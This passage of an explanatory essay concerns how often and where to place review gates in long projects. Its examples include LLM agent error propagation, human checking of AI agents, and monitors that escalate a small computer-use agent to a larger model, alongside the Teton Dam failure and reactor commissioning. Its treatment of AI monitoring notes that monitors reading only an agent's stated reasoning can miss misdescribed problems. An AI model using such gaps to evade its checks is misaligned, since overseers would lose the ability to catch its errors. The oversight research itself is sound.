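In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested separate parts of a task with a small Qwen3 model that did not reason before answering. The model processed and numbered 400 records in a row, and in 20 runs it never miscounted. But when Serval changed one number in the model's history by ten, the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the correct number came before each later message, the model returned to the right count within two steps in every run.

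Two other additions, irrelevant text before each record and a list of the records' codes, each caused counting errors in all 20 runs. The list did help the model spot duplicates, so more information can improve one part of a task while making another worse.

Sometimes a later step fails only because it uses an earlier wrong result. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), errors specific to long tasks accounted for 52% to 69% of failures in data analysis, depending on the model, and the largest category was wrong intermediate results that spread to later steps. Someone has to correct the wrong result itself, because hiding the history would not fix these errors.

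### Repairing without re-planning everything

Serval's reminder corrected one number and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. At a gate, a reviewer can likewise check whether the work has departed from the prediction and, if it has, stop the work or repair the affected part. Re-planning every later action is riskier because it also reopens sound decisions.

*SIRIS* (2026) measured how models' choices changed when they reconsidered whether errors in a simulation undermined its recommendations. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, for a net gain of only two.

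Re-planning is more likely to do net harm when most of the plan is already sound. If 30 steps remain and each has a 1% chance of a flaw, they contain 0.3 flaws on average. A review that repairs 90% of the flaws but introduces flaws into 1% of the sound steps removes 0.27 flaws and adds about 0.30, leaving the plan slightly worse. A reviewer can avoid much of this harm by reopening only the steps that the new evidence affects.

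A repair may also have to change more than the plan, because revising a decision does not undo what the agent has already done to its environment. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (2026) makes this point and presents a method that returns the agent to an earlier state while keeping a summary of what it learned from the failed attempt. *AgentRewind* (2026) found that letting agents return to earlier checkpoints improved their success on long tasks with several models. Neither approach works if the agent fails to recognise its error or has changed something it cannot restore.

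Training may improve recognition, but *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that planting errors in the training examples did not teach models to correct themselves, although disturbing the demonstrations helps robots learn to recover.

### From robots to gates

None of these experiments tested approvals between stages of a long project. A robot policy may choose 50 actions a second from little more than the current image, while a reviewer at a gate can consult records, ask questions and wait. The trouble robots have with human pauses is therefore weak evidence about how often a board should meet. The language-model experiments are closer to staged work by AI agents, but many used artificial steps and small or older models. Sinha and colleagues' results also suggest that reasoning can remove at least one of the problems.

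The danger of overcorrection probably carries over from robots to people, because it depends on how a planner responds to evidence. For example, a manager who moves staff after every weekly dip in output may disrupt teams that would have recovered without help. The experiments don't show how common this is in organisations.

Evidence that frequent re-planning adds error is not a reason to check less often for danger. A robot can carry out a chunk of 25 actions while a separate sensor checks for collisions at every step. Similarly, a reviewer can monitor a stage continuously for signs that it should stop, and leave the rest of the plan unchanged until the gate.

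## How long to run between observations

The interval between gates is the number of steps executed before anyone looks at the results, not how finely the text of the plan is divided. A short interval leaves the executor with little work to redo if the reviewer finds a flaw, but frequent gates take time and money.

### Balancing gates against rework

Suppose a gate costs as much as C steps of work, flaws arise at a rate of λ per step, and the executor has to redo the whole stage if the gate reveals a flaw. In a stage of k steps, the gate adds C/k to the cost of each step. The chance of a flaw in the stage is about λk, as long as that number is small, and a flaw costs k steps of rework. The expected rework is therefore λk² per stage, or λk per step. Together, gates and rework add roughly this much to the cost of each step:

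C/k + λk

Longer stages reduce the first term and increase the second. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at k = √(C/λ). With C = 4 and λ = 0.01, the best stage length is 20 steps, and gates and rework each add about 20% to the work in the plan.

Some failures show at once, as when a machine stops. The executor then loses only the work already done in that stage, which is half the stage on average. The rework term becomes λk/2 and the best length becomes √(2C/λ), or about 28 steps. Computer scientists call this the Young–Daly rule and use it to decide how often a long computation should save its state so it can restart from there after a crash.

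The best stage length grows with the square root of the work a gate takes, so a gate that takes four times as much work justifies stages only twice as long. Moderate mistakes in stage length also make little difference. Stages of 10 or 40 steps instead of 20 would add about 50% extra work instead of 40%.

These formulas ignore the chance that a redone stage fails again, and the cost of its second gate. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, included both and derived an exact cost of (1 + C/k)/(1 − λ)ᵏ per step, assuming a perfect check. In the example, that lowers the best length from 20 steps to 18. For a plan of 60 steps, the formula gives these totals:

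| Steps per stage | Stages | Expected total cost, in steps of work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 303 |
| 5 | 12 | 114 |
| 10 | 6 | 93 |
| 20 | 3 | 88 |
| 30 | 2 | 92 |
| 60 | 1 | 117 |

Running 10 to 30 steps between gates is reasonable here. A gate after every step is by far the worst choice, because the gates then use four times as many resources as the work.

### Saving a training run on 504 GPUs

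Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) compares the Young–Daly rule with what a real team did. The team trained a language model with 102 billion parameters on a cluster of 504 GPUs in late 2025. Over 1,294 hours of training, 23 runs ended abnormally, or one every 56.2 hours on average. Saving the model's state took an estimated 18 to 32 seconds.

The team trained the model on short texts first and then on longer ones, and the interval between saves changed from phase to phase:

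| Phase | Time per save | Interval used | Calculated best interval | Extra cost as run | Extra cost at best interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short texts | 18 s | 133.5 min | 44.9 min | 2.20% | 1.33% |
| Longer texts | 31.7 s | 199 min | 59.7 min | 3.22% | 1.77% |
| Longest texts | 30 s | 81.5 min | 58.1 min | 1.82% | 1.72% |

The last column counts only saving and lost work. Lablup reports its figure for the longest texts, and the other two follow from the same formula.

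In the first two phases, the team saved about a third as often as the rule recommends. In the first phase, this wasted less than 1% of training time, or about 12 minutes a day. That is a small loss for one computer, but it matters more for hundreds of expensive ones.

The runs that ended abnormally lost 0.98 hours of progress on average, close to half of the first phase's interval, which is the loss assumed in the rule. But the losses were uneven, partly because operators deliberately stopped some runs just after a save. Lablup therefore treats the calculated intervals as reference points. Loading the saved state and data after a restart took another 33 minutes on average. This delay does not affect the best interval, because it is the same however recent the last save was.

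Some errors corrupt a computation's numbers without crashing it, so they are detected only after a delay. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013) studied such errors in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*. They proved that, to a close approximation, the delay does not change the best interval between saves, because it follows every error and so has the same effect as a longer restart.

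This result holds only if the team keeps every saved state and knows which ones predate the error. If it keeps only the last few, all of them may be corrupted by the time anyone notices the error. Suppose a team keeps three and errors take 20 steps on average to appear, with exponentially distributed delays. By the bound Aupy and colleagues use, the chance that an error predates all three is at most about 14% with a save every 20 steps and 2% with a save every 40. A reliable check just before a save removes this danger, because the team then always has one state it knows to be sound.

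Saves and checks also don't have to be equally frequent. If saving is quick and checking is slow, Aupy and colleagues' model allows several saves between checks. When a check fails, the team can look for the latest sound save and redo only the work after it. A project team can do the same by keeping dated versions of its work between gates.

### When people check an AI agent

In everyday software, the main drawback of a gate is often the time it takes from the user. In *When Should Users Check?* (2026), Zhou, Roy and colleagues first watched eight people supervise commercial AI agents on five tasks, including booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. After the first task, participants saw only the finished result before deciding whether it was right. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

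Most participants took the same four actions. They compared the final screen with what they wanted (confirmation). If it looked wrong, they went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first mistake (diagnosis). They then told the agent how to fix it (correction) and waited while the agent repeated the work from that point (redo). Of 40 trials, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction.

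The researchers turned this pattern into a model of the user's time. Each step has a probability of being correct, and once the agent makes a mistake, everything after it is wrong until somebody corrects the mistake. If a check succeeds, the user never has to revisit the earlier steps. If it fails, the user inspects the steps since the last successful check one by one until they find the first mistake. A program works backwards from the end of the task and finds, for each possible starting point, the next check that minimises the expected time remaining.

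Here, unlike in the basic derivation, the agent redoes only the steps from the mistake onwards, but the user also spends time finding the mistake. If confirming takes c seconds, inspecting one step takes d and redoing one takes r, the extra time per step is roughly c/k + λk(d + r)/2. The best number of steps between checks is then about √(2c/(λ(d + r))). In one of Zhou and colleagues' simulations, an image-editing agent got 91% of steps right, and c, d and r were 10, 3 and 10 seconds. The approximation gives a check about every four steps.

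To test the full model, Zhou and colleagues recruited 48 people from a university to supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart in 8 steps, edited an image in 12 and played a cooking game in 16. They fixed the agent's speed and planted mistakes copied from real agents. Each person supervised every type of task twice, once with checks at points chosen using the model and once with a check only at the end. The two versions had different content but a mistake in the same place, and the order varied between participants. Everyone also did one trial without a mistake.

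Intermediate checks reduced the average time per task by 13.5%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. The reduction was 17.4% for shopping, 15.6% for the game and 7.5% for image editing. Participants spent more time confirming in total, but each confirmation took 38% less time because they had fewer steps to consider. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred to check at the end.

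Intermediate checks cut the time taken by about 29% when the mistake came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle. When the mistake came late, they increased it by 4.5%, because the earlier checks had found nothing and little work was left to save.

The experiment probably overstates the average saving in ordinary use. The paired tasks all contained a mistake, but at the accuracy rates that Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would have none, and extra checks would only slow those down. The experiment also used a single check at the end as its comparison, which is a weak alternative. In simulations, the model's schedule was only slightly better than checking at random points at the best frequency. Getting the number of checks about right therefore seems to matter more than their exact positions, at least when every step is equally risky.

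The best number of checks falls as the agent becomes more reliable. Under the model, checking almost every step of a 16-step image-editing task is best if the agent gets 70% of steps right or fewer. The best number drops rapidly above 80%, and at 99% it is a single check at the end. A schedule that suited an older agent may therefore waste time with a more reliable one.

Users sometimes misjudge how reliable an agent is. Many participants thought that filling a shopping cart was trivial and needed few checks, but agents often failed at it. A record of the agent's past mistakes on similar steps is a better guide to its reliability than how difficult the task looks.

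### Imperfect checks and cheap checks

Zhao and colleagues applied the exact formula to GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced public model in September 2026. The model worked through chains of 16 calculations on very large numbers and got about 4.9% of the steps wrong. Before running the test, the researchers predicted which interval between checks would require the fewest model calls in total. For checks counted as 1, 4 and 16 model calls, they predicted intervals of 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, and each required the fewest calls of the intervals tested.

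This was a favourable test, because a program could calculate the right answer and check each stage perfectly. A reviewer with such a program would not need the model. Zhao and colleagues also found that error rates varied sharply between points in the chain, so a single rate did not describe the model's mistakes well, even though the cost predictions were accurate.

Suppose a model gets 5% of steps wrong, and a check on each step passes 10% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones. If the model retries each step until it passes, about 0.55% of accepted steps will be wrong. Requiring each step to pass two such checks reduces this to about 0.06%, but raises the average number of attempts per step from 1.10 to 1.17, because the second check also rejects some right steps. The two-check figures assume that the checks make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if they use the same method.

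Quick, imperfect checks within a stage, such as automatic tests, can allow longer stages between thorough checks, provided they catch the kinds of flaw that matter. In another of Zhao and colleagues' examples, 5% of steps are wrong and a perfect check of a whole stage takes as much effort as two steps. With no other checks, total effort is lowest when stages have about five steps, and the plan then takes 1.81 times the effort of doing every step once with no checks. A quick check can be added after every step that takes a fifth of the effort of a step, passes 1% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones. By their formula, the thorough checks can then be about 51 steps apart, and the total falls to 1.41 times.

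### Where the formulas mislead

These calculations count only the time it takes to redo flawed work, but a wrong email or a deleted file can do far more harm than that. If the harm grows for as long as the flaw remains, stages should be shorter. In the first example, suppose a flaw does harm equal to ten steps of work for every step it remains. It remains for half the stage on average, so the average loss per step becomes C/k + 6λk, and the best length falls from 20 steps to about 8.

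Shorter stages do not help if the harm happens all at once, because the damage is the same for any value of k. The reviewer has to prevent it with a test or a check just before the dangerous step. Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checks before such actions, however accurate the agent seems.

The formulas also use one failure rate for the whole plan. Suppose ten steps of a 60-step plan each have a 4% chance of a flaw and the other fifty each have a 0.4% chance. The average is still 1%, which gives stages of 20 steps, but the risky steps need stages of about 10 and the others need stages of about 32. When Zhou and colleagues put four unreliable steps in the middle of a simulated task, their model likewise moved more of the checks there.

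Failures may also cluster near the start. Lablup could trace ten failures to a specific machine and time. Four of these came within five hours of the start of a session, three of them on the same day. At a constant rate of one failure every 56 hours, only about one in ten would come that early. The AI agents described earlier also tended to make their first serious mistakes early in a run. A new team, tool or supplier is therefore a good reason for a short first stage. Later stages can be longer if the results are good, although ten sound steps are only weak evidence of a low failure rate.

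A longer stage is usually also harder to check. Suppose the gate in the first example takes 2 steps of work plus a tenth of a step for every step in the stage. A 20-step stage still takes 4 steps of work to check, but the best length by the exact formula falls from 18 steps to about 13. If all the work of checking is proportional to the number of steps, longer stages add rework without reducing checking, so the reviewer should check every step. Accuracy can also fall as stages get longer, as it did for the models that had to find the first error in long agent runs.

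People who have to approve too many things stop examining them carefully, a drawback of more frequent checks that the formulas omit. Reviewing a stage before its effects have had time to appear also has no benefit.

### Choosing the position of a gate

The calculated length is a rough guide to how many gates a plan needs. A better rule for placing them is to put one where an outcome becomes observable, and one before any jump in exposure (how much is at stake) or commitment.

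Suppose the formula puts a gate after step 20 of a computer migration. At that point the team is halfway through copying a database. Nobody can test the copy until step 23, and customers start using it at step 24. The gate belongs after step 23, when the team can test the copy before a fault would affect customers. If the team planned to cancel the old system at step 22, it should postpone the cancellation until after the gate. TSB similarly gave up its fallback too early.

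Experiments with AI agents provide some support for timing checks by events. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) gave routine computer tasks to a small, cheap model and used a larger one when needed. One monitor checked for signs that the small model was stuck, such as repeated actions, and another checked for milestones, where the small model had completed a recognisable part of the task. At each milestone, the larger model compared the current screen with the one from the last successful check and judged whether the work still matched the user's request.

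Wei and colleagues report that checking when monitors detected a milestone or a problem worked better and cost less than checking at fixed intervals. It was about as successful as using the large model throughout and cost up to 74.6% less. Much of that saving came from giving routine work to a cheaper, small model, so the figure does not measure the value of milestones alone. The monitors' only input was the small model's stated reasoning and actions, so they could miss a milestone or a problem that the model described wrongly.

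Checks that depend on events need scheduled checks as a backup. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes agents that can ask for a review when they notice a problem but also face scheduled reviews, because these can find a lack of progress that the agent has not recognised. A project can likewise set a maximum time between gates in case the next milestone never arrives.

When a plan will produce no observable outcome for a long time, the planner may be able to create an earlier one by reordering the work. For example, a team that plans to convert all its records before testing them could convert one department's records first and let that department use them. This may take longer than converting everything at once, but it gives the reviewer a result to judge while most of the records are still in the old system.

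## Preparing a gate: predictions, limits and a safe place to stop

Once the planner knows where a stage will end, the reviewer has to decide what to look for there and how to respond. The reviewer should do this before the stage begins and write the decisions down in a gate record that fits on one page.

Suppose a group of twelve clinics is replacing its appointment system. In the first stage, the project team will move one clinic, Northside, and run it on the new system for ten working days. The team and the reviewer fill in the record from top to bottom:

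| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Stage | Move Northside's bookings to the new system on 7 September and use it until 18 September, for about 1,500 appointments. |
| Predicted outcome | About 5 wrong or missing appointments, as on the old system. No urgent appointment lost. |
| Measurement | The records office, which does not report to the project team, compares each day's list with referral letters and patients' confirmation messages. |
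| Continue if | There are 8 errors or fewer and no urgent appointment is lost. |
| Hold if | There are 9 to 20 errors, or the count is incomplete. |
| Stop if | There are more than 20 errors, or one urgent appointment is lost. Northside then goes back at once, without waiting for the gate. |
| Limits | The team may change Northside's records only and spend up to £40,000. Nobody may cancel the old system's licence, which runs to 31 December. |
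| Way back | The team copies new bookings to the old system every night. Switching back takes four hours, and the team rehearsed it on 1 September. The duty manager can order it. |
| Holding state | Northside stays on the new system, a receptionist checks each day's list by hand, and no other clinic moves. This can last until 30 November. |
| If nobody decides | The gate is on 21 September. Without a decision that day, the hold begins. Without one by 5 October, Northside goes back to the old system. |

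The thresholds have to allow for chance. If errors occur independently and the new system is as good as the old one, Northside will have 8 errors or fewer, and so pass, about 93% of the time. A system that made twice as many errors would pass 33% of the time, and one that made three times as many would pass 4% of the time. A reviewer who needs to detect a doubling should therefore ask for a longer stage. Over twenty days, with a limit of 14 errors, a system as good as the old one would pass 92% of the time, and one that made twice as many errors would pass only 10% of the time.

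The last entry matters because reviewers go on holiday, disagree or wait for more information. If the record has no instruction for these cases, the executor will probably carry on.

### Why the record comes first

People who have spent money on a stage can usually find a reason to accept its results, as TSB did after the outages in its early moves. They can still do this if a threshold was written down in advance, but it will be clear that they have changed the standard.

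It also stops the team from choosing whichever measure looks best afterwards. Suppose there are three independent measures, and a system twice as bad as the old one has a one-in-three chance of passing each. If the team can pick a measure after seeing the results, the bad system has about a 70% chance of passing.

If a threshold turns out to be wrong, the reviewer should change it in writing and give the evidence for the change. The executor should not be able to change it alone.

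Writing the prediction early also gives the team time to arrange the measurement. Whoever fills in the measurement entry has to name an instrument and a person to read it, so the team finds out early if it has neither.

The person who measures should not depend on the executor, who has an incentive to report success and may share the misunderstanding that caused a fault. The executor's account is still useful, since the executor often knows best where to look for the cause of a problem. When the measurements and the executor's account disagree, the work should hold until someone can explain why.

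*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar record for AI agents that run computer networks and cloud services. This "operational assurance contract" lists the tools an agent may use at each level of authority, the evidence it must supply, the checks it cannot bypass, its budget, how to roll back changes, and the audit requirements. The paper also separates permission to draft a change from permission to apply it.

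Bilal and colleagues point out that a document describing such duties does not enforce them. Likewise, an account that cannot edit the other eleven clinics' records is a stronger safeguard than an instruction to leave those records alone. The contract is the researchers' own synthesis of the literature, and they do not claim to have tested it on working systems. They found fairly strong evidence about agents that read data and diagnose faults, but much less about agents that change anything.

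### Approving the outline and the next stage

A gate record covers one stage, but the reviewer also has to know where the stages lead, so the reviewer approves the whole plan in outline and the next stage in detail. For the clinics, the outline might give the goal, the order of the moves, the total budget and the conditions that must be met before the group gives up the old system. Approving the outline does not authorize moving a second clinic. The planner has to write a second gate record for that move after seeing how the first stage went.

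Later stages can stay rough because their details depend on results that don't exist yet. If Northside's receptionists need a week of training instead of a day, a detailed timetable for the other clinics would be wrong. Anything that takes a long time to arrange is an exception. If extending the old licence requires three months' notice, the outline has to include the notice deadline from the start, even though the extension only matters near the end.

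Control engineers have a counterpart called receding-horizon control, or model predictive control, which is common in oil refineries and chemical plants. At each step, a controller measures the plant's current state, x₀, and uses a model, xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), to predict how the plant would respond to a sequence of actions u₀, u₁, …, uₙ₋₁. It looks for the sequence with the lowest total cost that keeps the plant within its limits on temperature, pressure and so on. The controller carries out only u₀, then measures again and computes a new sequence that extends one step further into the future.

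The sequence corresponds to the outline, u₀ corresponds to the next stage, and the new measurement corresponds to the outcome observation. The controller never carries out most of the later actions as first computed, but it has to compute them to choose a sensible first action. A controller that computed only one step ahead might heat a tank quickly and then be unable to cool it in time.

### Sound stages with no safe continuation

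Planning a fixed number of steps ahead is not always enough. Suppose a cart is standing 20 metres from a wall. At each step the driver can raise or lower its speed by 1 metre per step, or leave it unchanged, and the cart then moves at the new speed. The driver wants to cover the distance quickly and plans two steps ahead.

After four steps of speeding up, the cart is at 10 metres with a speed of 4. If the driver plans only two steps ahead, he can speed up again, reach 15 metres with a speed of 5, and make one more move without hitting the wall. But a cart with a speed of 5 needs another 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 metres to stop, and at 15 metres it has only 5. Speeding up at 10 metres therefore makes the crash unavoidable, although it happens only two steps after the cart reaches 15 metres.

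A project can get into the same trouble if its team uses up the spare budget in one stage, releases the staff who know the old system in the next, and lets a contract lapse in a third. Each stage may look reasonable to a reviewer who asks only whether that stage will succeed.

The remedy in control theory is recursive feasibility, which means a controller with an acceptable plan now will also have one at every later step. For a reviewer, the rule is to approve a stage only if a safe continuation exists from every state in which the stage may end. At 10 metres, the driver could keep the speed at 4, because the cart would reach 14 metres with exactly the 6 metres it needs to stop, but speeding up would break the rule.

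The words "every state" make the rule stricter. Suppose the track is wet and the next step might carry the cart up to a metre farther than expected. If the driver keeps the same speed, the cart could end up at 15 metres, where it would need 6 metres to stop and have only 5, so the driver has to brake immediately. The cart will then be at 13 or 14 metres with a speed of 3, and will need only 3 metres to stop.

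Let w stand for whatever the planner cannot predict, and let S be the set of safe states. The reviewer may approve stage u from state x only if the resulting state, f(x, u, w), is in S for every w considered possible. A state is in S only if it is within the limits and at least one action available there, which may be to wait, passes the same test.

Engineers often guarantee recursive feasibility by requiring every computed sequence to end in a state where the system can remain indefinitely, such as a cart at rest. This works because, after the controller carries out the first action, the rest of the old sequence followed by "stay there" is still an acceptable plan, so the controller always has at least one. If the model is imperfect, the limits need a margin for the largest expected deviation.

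By the same argument, if the reviewer cannot agree on a new stage, the executor defaults to completing the safe ending that the reviewer approved last time. This requires a safe holding state, in which the work can wait without growing harm. The clinics can wait safely until 30 November, after which the old licence is too close to expiry. An aircraft can circle an airport until its fuel runs low. A builder may have no such state halfway through pouring a concrete floor, and so should start only after settling everything that could interrupt the work.

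The rule requires the reviewer to decide which mishaps to count. No stage will pass if every conceivable mishap counts, but a guarantee that counts only likely ones won't cover the rest. When a stage fails the test, the planner can shorten it or put resources into a better way to stop. If neither is possible, the reviewer can accept a stated risk, but should not treat continuing as safe.

### The first filling of Teton Dam

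In November 1975 the US Bureau of Reclamation, which builds federal dams in the western states, finished the embankment of Teton Dam in Idaho, an earth dam 305 feet (93 metres) high. The first filling tests a new dam, because water presses on the structure and the surrounding rock for the first time. The Bureau's 1971 design instructions allowed the water to rise at any rate up to 5,200 feet above sea level, but by no more than 1 foot a day above that. Harold Arthur, the Bureau's director of design and construction, later told Congress that this limit would allow time for repairs if the dam had outlets able to control the rate of filling.

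The dam had two such outlets. *Failure of Teton Dam* (Chadwick, Casagrande and colleagues, 1976), an independent panel's report, gives their capacities as 3,400 cubic feet per second for the main river outlet and 850 for the auxiliary one. The designers knew that flow from melting snow would exceed the auxiliary outlet's capacity from May, so their instructions called for the main outlet to be ready by 1 May.

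Workers closed the main outlet on 3 October 1975 to finish building it, and the reservoir began to fill. The contractor was due to complete the outlet by 31 March 1976. Until then, the instructions required staff to keep the auxiliary outlet fully open. Instead, they released about 300 cubic feet per second, the amount needed downstream, until early May and stored the rest. By the panel's figures, they stored about 70% of the water that arrived in April.

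On 3 March the engineer in charge of construction, Robert Robison, asked for permission to exceed the limit of 1 foot a day. Four of his five reasons were benefits of a full reservoir, such as earlier power generation and a chance to see how well the underground seal against leaks was working. The fifth was that high river flows before the main outlet was ready would make the limit impossible to keep.

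Arthur's office raised the limit to 2 feet a day on 23 March. It relied on normal groundwater readings and on nineteen observation wells, which it expected to warn of trouble. But nobody had positioned the wells to monitor the dam, and Chadwick and colleagues describe their value for that purpose as "incidental and minimal". Devices to measure seepage were still missing, as were all the planned survey points on the dam's downstream face.

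The snowmelt was heavy, as the Bureau's forecasts had indicated, and the main outlet was behind schedule. From 11 May until the failure, the water rose by an average of 3.0 feet a day, and the daily rise peaked at 4.3 feet on 18 May. Chadwick and colleagues call this "virtual non-control" of the filling rate.

On 14 May Robison told head office in Denver that the main outlet would not be ready before 10 June, because workers were still painting the tunnel's steel lining. Opening it sooner would mean extra cleaning and delay claims from the contractor. He asked for comments, and the water rose another 65 feet while he waited for an answer. The reply, dated 4 June, approved waiting for the paint unless problems developed, but it was still in the post when the dam failed.

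Other warnings were just as slow to arrive. Water levels in the wells on the right side of the dam rose rapidly after mid-May. Robison later told Congress that staff had not considered this an emergency because the wells on the left side were unaffected. Staff sent the readings to Denver by the usual route, and they arrived after the dam had failed. A threshold for the wells, written before the filling began, might have prompted staff to telephone instead.

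On 3 June staff found two small springs of clear water more than 1,000 feet downstream of the dam, and on 4 June they found a third within 200 feet of it. According to *The Teton Dam Failure* (Graham, 2008), nobody was at the dam from 12:30 to 7:00 the next morning, when workers arrived and noticed a slightly muddy leak. Between 9:30 and 10:00 Robison considered warning residents, but decided against it because he saw no imminent emergency and did not want to cause a panic. At about 10:30 water burst through the face of the dam. He called the sheriffs at 10:43, and the dam gave way at 11:57.

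Graham lists eleven deaths, six of them by drowning, though the panel attributed fourteen deaths to the failure. The flood left about 25,000 people homeless, according to *Failure of Teton Dam* (Eikenberry, Arthur and colleagues, 1977), the report of a review group from several federal agencies.

### What a hold could have changed

A working main outlet would not have saved the dam on the last morning. Even with no inflow, both outlets at full capacity would have lowered the reservoir by only about a foot in the five hours between the first leak and the collapse. A method for reversing a step has to work fast enough to prevent the failure it is meant for, or the warning has to come much earlier.

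In the preceding weeks the outlet could have made a large difference to the water level. Chadwick and colleagues calculated that the two outlets together could have kept the rise to 1 foot a day even at the peak of the snowmelt, when inflow was about 4,100 cubic feet per second. The outlets could not have stopped the rise entirely at that point, because their combined capacity at those water levels was about 3,600 cubic feet per second. Keeping to the limit would also have meant exceeding the safe capacity of the river channel downstream by up to 30% for short periods, and someone would have had to accept that in advance.

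Without the main outlet, the officials in Denver could change the permitted filling rate but had little control over the actual one. Refusing Robison's request in March would not have slowed the river. They could have ordered larger releases through the auxiliary outlet, and perhaps opened the main one in late May by sacrificing the paint, but neither would have completely stopped the reservoir from filling during the snowmelt. However carefully reviewers examine the evidence, a review is a gate only if someone can hold the work.

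By the standard of recursive feasibility, the important decision came much earlier, on 3 October, when workers closed the main outlet. After that, the work could continue safely only if the contractor finished on time. If the contractor was late, which was a realistic possibility, the reservoir would fill at a rate nobody could control. The outlet should have stayed open until there was a plan for a delay, such as a second outlet large enough for the snowmelt or a firm date for reopening the main one even if it was still unpainted.

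The investigators doubted that slower filling alone would have prevented the failure. Both groups blamed the design, which left the dam's core of easily eroded silt without enough protection from water moving through cracked rock. Chadwick and colleagues concluded that slower filling would only have delayed a similar failure. But they also thought that with filling at 1 foot a day and pressure gauges in the right places, staff might have seen the danger early enough to lower the water and investigate. They considered it equally possible that the slower rate would only have postponed the collapse.

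Eikenberry and colleagues wrote that the effect of the filling rate "cannot be analyzed", but did not believe that the faster rate had affected the dam. They also thought that no one could have predicted the failure, even with the best instruments of the time. Arthur was a member of this group, so its opinion on the rate was not independent of the office that had relaxed the limit. He had also told Congress that the Bureau had relaxed such limits 36 times without problems, and that in eight cases a reservoir had risen faster than Teton's did. That record is some evidence that fast filling alone is not very dangerous for a sound dam, but the limit was meant to give people time to discover whether the dam had a defect.

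The case study *Teton Dam (Idaho, 1976)* likewise treats the failure as probably inevitable, but argues that a usable low-level outlet could have reduced the amount of water released, and that round-the-clock monitoring might have lessened the harm downstream. If the reservoir had risen 1 foot a day from 5,200 feet, it would have been about 58 feet lower on 5 June and would not have reached the level at which the dam failed until early August. The two-month delay could have saved the dam only if someone had found the flaw in that time.

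## Raising exposure in steps: commissioning machines and releasing software

Commissioning means bringing a newly built system into operation and checking that it meets its design. Incremental commissioning does this in steps. Engineers starting up a reactor or particle accelerator begin at a level where a failure would do little damage, and raise the power or current only after they have the results from the present level. Software developers do the same with the number of users, and drug researchers raise doses in much the same way. The engineers make sure they can hold the system at each level while they check it, which nobody could do with the water at Teton Dam.

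### Starting up a nuclear reactor

A leaking pipe in a new nuclear plant spills only water if there is no fuel in the reactor. Once the reactor has run at high power, its fuel contains radioactive products that go on giving off heat after shutdown, and the same leak could be dangerous. The order of the tests therefore matters a great deal. IAEA's *SSG-28 Commissioning for Nuclear Power Plants*, a safety guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, recommends milder conditions before harsher ones, with a review after each stage:

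| Stage | What staff do | What they need before going on |
|---|---|---|
| Tests without fuel | Run pumps, valves and instruments cold, then at operating temperature and pressure | Approved results for all the tests |
| Fuel loading | Add fuel in increments while counting neutrons | Counts that match predictions, and an independent check of where each piece of fuel is |
| First criticality | Raise reactivity in ever smaller steps until the chain reaction sustains itself | An explanation for every unexpected change |
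| Low-power tests | Run at the lowest power that gives reliable measurements | No significant difference between the measurements and the safety analysis |
| Power ascension | Go to 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100% of full power, testing at each level | A review of the results at that level |

At each review, staff also decide whether the results call for changes to the later stages.

Most of the time for testing a new nuclear reactor comes before fuel is loaded. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, notes that schedules have typically allowed at least nine months for tests before fuel loading and three for those afterwards. Some tests have to wait until the reactor is working. The NRC's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013) gives the example of closing the main steam valves against a high flow of steam. The NRC therefore advises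 ordering the tests so that the plant's safety never depends entirely on untested equipment.

Even a simple test can show less than it seems to. Companion guidelines from the IAEA describe a tester who finds a light switch on, enters the room and sees the lamp lit. But the lamp may be on another circuit, or the switch may be stuck. The tester also has to turn the lamp off, measure the current with it on and off, and check that no other lamp in the building changes.

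The approach to criticality shows why small steps can be so informative. Suppose each neutron in the reactor leads to k neutrons in the next generation, on average, and a steady source adds S neutrons per generation. As long as k is below 1, the total settles at

S(1 + k + k² + …) = S/(1 − k)

At k = 0.9 the total is 10 times what the source alone would give, and at k = 0.99 it is 100 times. Each time the neutron count doubles, the reactor has covered half the remaining distance to k = 1, where the chain reaction sustains itself. The inverse of the count falls towards zero as k approaches 1, so operators can plot it to estimate where criticality will occur before they reach it. Under the IAEA's guide, operators keep checking that estimate and shut the reactor down at once if reactivity changes unexpectedly.

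During power ascension, each step becomes smaller relative to the power already reached. The step from 10% to 25% multiplies the power by two and a half, while the last step, from 90% to 100%, adds only a ninth. For pressurized-water reactors, the most common type, the NRC recommends hold points at about 25, 50 and 75%, where designated staff must approve the results. It also notes that staff can repair faults found during the ascent more easily if the reactor has produced little power so far, because it then contains few radioactive products. The owner of the Watts Bar 2 reactor in Tennessee ran more than 40 tests during startup and paused at 30, 50 and 75%, according to Power Magazine's *Watts Bar Unit 2 Nuclear Plant Completes Power Ascension Testing*.

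Good results at one level do not automatically justify moving to the next. The NRC's *Power Level Plateau Data Review* (1980) lists what inspectors should verify before a reactor goes above 25% power. The operator must have finished the tests, explained every anomaly, extrapolated the results and compared the extrapolation with the plant's predicted performance. A temperature that is within limits at 25% but rising faster than predicted could therefore stop the power increase.

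### The Large Hadron Collider

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, also raised the power of its largest machine in steps, and still had a serious accident. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) uses a ring of magnets to steer two proton beams into each other. Its main circuits carry thousands of amperes through superconducting cable, which has no electrical resistance at the machine's working temperature, 1.9 degrees above absolute zero. Higher current allows higher beam energy, up to a design value of 7 teraelectronvolts (TeV) per beam. The ring has eight sectors with separate main circuits, so engineers could test each sector separately.

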